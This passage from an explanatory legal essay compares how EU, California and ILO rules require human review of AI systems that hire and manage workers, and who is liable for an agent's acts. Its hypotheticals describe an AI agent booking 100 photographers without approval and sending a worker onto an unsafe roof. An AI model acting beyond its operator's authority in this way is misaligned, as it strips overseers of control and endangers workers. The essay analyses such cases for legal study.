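A worker normally can't use a directive to sue a private company until her country has passed a law to apply it. The photographer in Milan can therefore rely on Italy's new law, but the one in Lyon has to wait for France, whose labour minister has acknowledged the delay. Until then, she can use the GDPR. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and in 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for delays in applying the directive on whistleblowers.

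### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves, whether or not a platform is involved. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to recruit or select people, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. The category expressly includes access to self-employment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Workers can ask for an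 explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

A general-purpose agent is hard to fit into this scheme because its developer may not have intended it for recruitment. But a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The owner could arguably take on these duties just by telling an ordinary assistant to screen and choose photographers. They are far more than a small firm could manage for a $350 errand. I doubt legislators intended this result, but the text can be read that way.

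None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### California and the "No Robo Bosses" bills

California has two sets of rules that are relevant to the visit in San Francisco. The first is a set of regulations on automated decisions, which the state's privacy agency finalised in September 2025. Businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover "significant decisions", including hiring and opportunities for independent contractors, so an offer to a freelance photographer could qualify.

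They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. analyse the output together with any other relevant information; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

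An owner who saw only a worker's number and a price before approving would probably fail the second condition. She would probably meet it if she reviewed the profile, the runners-up and the task, even if she agreed with the agent every time. A business without such a reviewer must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, it need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

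California's privacy law usually exempts small firms. It covers businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A large marketplace is much more likely to be covered than the owner.

The second set, from California's Civil Rights Council, has applied since October 2025. It confirms that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems, including those that only help a person decide, and requires employers to keep the related records for four years. Adding a reviewer therefore doesn't protect an employer from a discrimination claim. Illinois has also prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026. It requires employers to notify workers, but doesn't require human review.

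The "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, would have gone further by barring employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. When an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to gather other evidence. California's legislature passed the bill in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and its notice rules unfocused. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version in 2026, so employers in the state should check its current status. A similar bill in Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act of 2023, expired without becoming law.

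### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (De Stefano, 2026, *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*). The United States voted against it (Littler, *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*).

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to make platforms tell workers, before engaging them, about automated systems. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their access to work. They can also request a review, "as appropriate", if software withholds their pay, suspends their account or ends their engagement. Platforms must have "appropriate human involvement" in this process.

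De Stefano's summary calls this meaningful human review, which is a generous reading because the treaty doesn't define the human involvement, set a deadline or reserve any decision for a person. De Stefano discloses having advised the workers' side in the negotiations and describes the text as a compromise.

The treaty's definition of a platform may suit marketplaces for agents better than the EU's definition, because it includes businesses that only "facilitate" work. But De Stefano argues that it excludes a site that only lets people post adverts and does not structure the work, payment, matching or ratings. The definition would therefore probably cover a marketplace with escrow and reviews if the marketplace also used automated decision-making.

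Workers may also leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger, without undue consequences. A photographer who refused to climb onto a roof would have good grounds to object if the marketplace then ranked her lower.

The treaty takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027. Even then, it can apply only in countries that have ratified it. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* questions why only platform workers should have these rights when the same software can manage people in an ordinary workplace.

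### How the tests compare

| Law | Competence | Information | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Amsterdam court applied it | Able to assess the case | All relevant facts, including the worker's side | Can change the decision | Before the decision, or afterwards under some exceptions |
| Platform Work Directive | Competence and training | Enough to explain the facts and reasons | Can override; protected from dismissal | Before an account or contract ends; within two weeks for reviews |
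| AI Act | Competence, training and support | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | Can disregard, reverse or stop | While the system is in use |
| California's privacy rules | Can interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Can make or change the decision | Before the decision, or on appeal |
| ILO convention | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | After the decision, on request |

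The laws agree most closely on the reviewer's authority. A reviewer who can only forward a complaint wouldn't satisfy any of the first four laws. OpenTrain's confirmation step gives the owner clear authority over a hire, but she could still have too little information if the agent left out the address.

These laws differ most in when human review must happen. Apart from the directive's rule on ending accounts and contracts, most let a firm automate the decision first and provide a human afterwards. Later review works reasonably well for a refused payment, because the marketplace can still pay, but poorly for a bad assignment, because the photographer has already made the trip.

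The rules also don't address workload. An employee who approves 400 offers a day might have excellent training and full authority, but only about a minute for each. The AI Act's provision on automation bias comes closest to addressing this, but making reviewers aware of the bias doesn't give them time to resist it. Regulators could reasonably require large employers to test reviewers with planted errors and keep the results.

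### Who is liable when nobody approved the hire

If the owner's agent books 100 photographers without asking her, the firm is probably bound by those contracts. Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. A tribunal in British Columbia took a similar approach in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

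JURIST leaves open whether the other party is the developer, the account's owner or the platform. I think the account's owner is by far the most likely, especially where the marketplace's terms also make the client responsible. The harder problem for a worker is finding that person. If an agent registered its own account with an email address, the photographer may have no one to bring a claim against, even if the claim is good.

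If courts treat the agent as a tool, the operator is bound by any offer it sends, even one she never wanted, as with a mistyped email. If they borrow the rules for human agents, she is bound only by acts that she authorised or that the worker could reasonably believe she had authorised. The two approaches would usually give the same result, because a photographer has no reason to doubt a $35 offer. The results could differ if the agent offered $3,500 for one picture.

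The law on mistakes would probably decide such a case anyway, since a photographer who realised that the price was an error could not hold the firm to it. The question is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court asked what the programmer had known, found that he had not known of any mistake, and upheld the contracts. By that reasoning, an operator may be bound by a very bad bargain that its agent makes with a worker's agent.

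If the agent sends a photographer onto a flat roof and she falls, she could argue that the firm was careless to let software instruct people without any check. According to JURIST, such a claim faces an obstacle because civil liability depends on what the operator should have foreseen, and an agent can produce an instruction that nobody wrote or could have predicted. This seems too pessimistic. The operator couldn't have predicted the roof but could have foreseen that an agent might send someone somewhere unsafe. A court would also consider whether the photographer should have refused.

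In the EU, the photographer may also have a claim against the agent's developer. A new product liability directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injury and some property damage that a defect causes, even without proof of carelessness. It doesn't cover lost fees, so it wouldn't help a worker whom an agent wrongly refused to pay. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and only once national law implements it. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

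A supplier may also share liability for discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California in 2024 let a rejected applicant pursue a claim against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Freelancers have less protection because the main US law against employment discrimination covers employees, but an older civil rights law prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, including contracts with freelancers.

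The widest gap is in criminal law, where most serious offences require intent, knowledge or recklessness. Krook considers an agent that has a lawful goal but commits a crime by hiring people to carry out parts of it. The agent is not a legal person, and possibly none of the people involved is guilty, because the user didn't ask for a crime, the developer couldn't predict it, and each worker may have thought the task was innocent.

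To close this gap, Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for users and workers who take risks that are common knowledge. People who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would commit an intent-based offence, and developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing the agent itself as impractical. JURIST suggests more generally that the law should consider who actually has control, regardless of the paperwork.

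Strict liability seems fairer for operators than for workers, because an operator can read the whole plan before the agent hires anyone, while a worker paid $10 to photograph a front door sees only her own task. Under the present rules, an operator may even be safer from prosecution if she never reads the instructions, because reading them would give her the knowledge a prosecutor has to prove. Krook's proposal would remove much of that advantage, since an operator who ignored a well-known risk could be liable even if she had read nothing.
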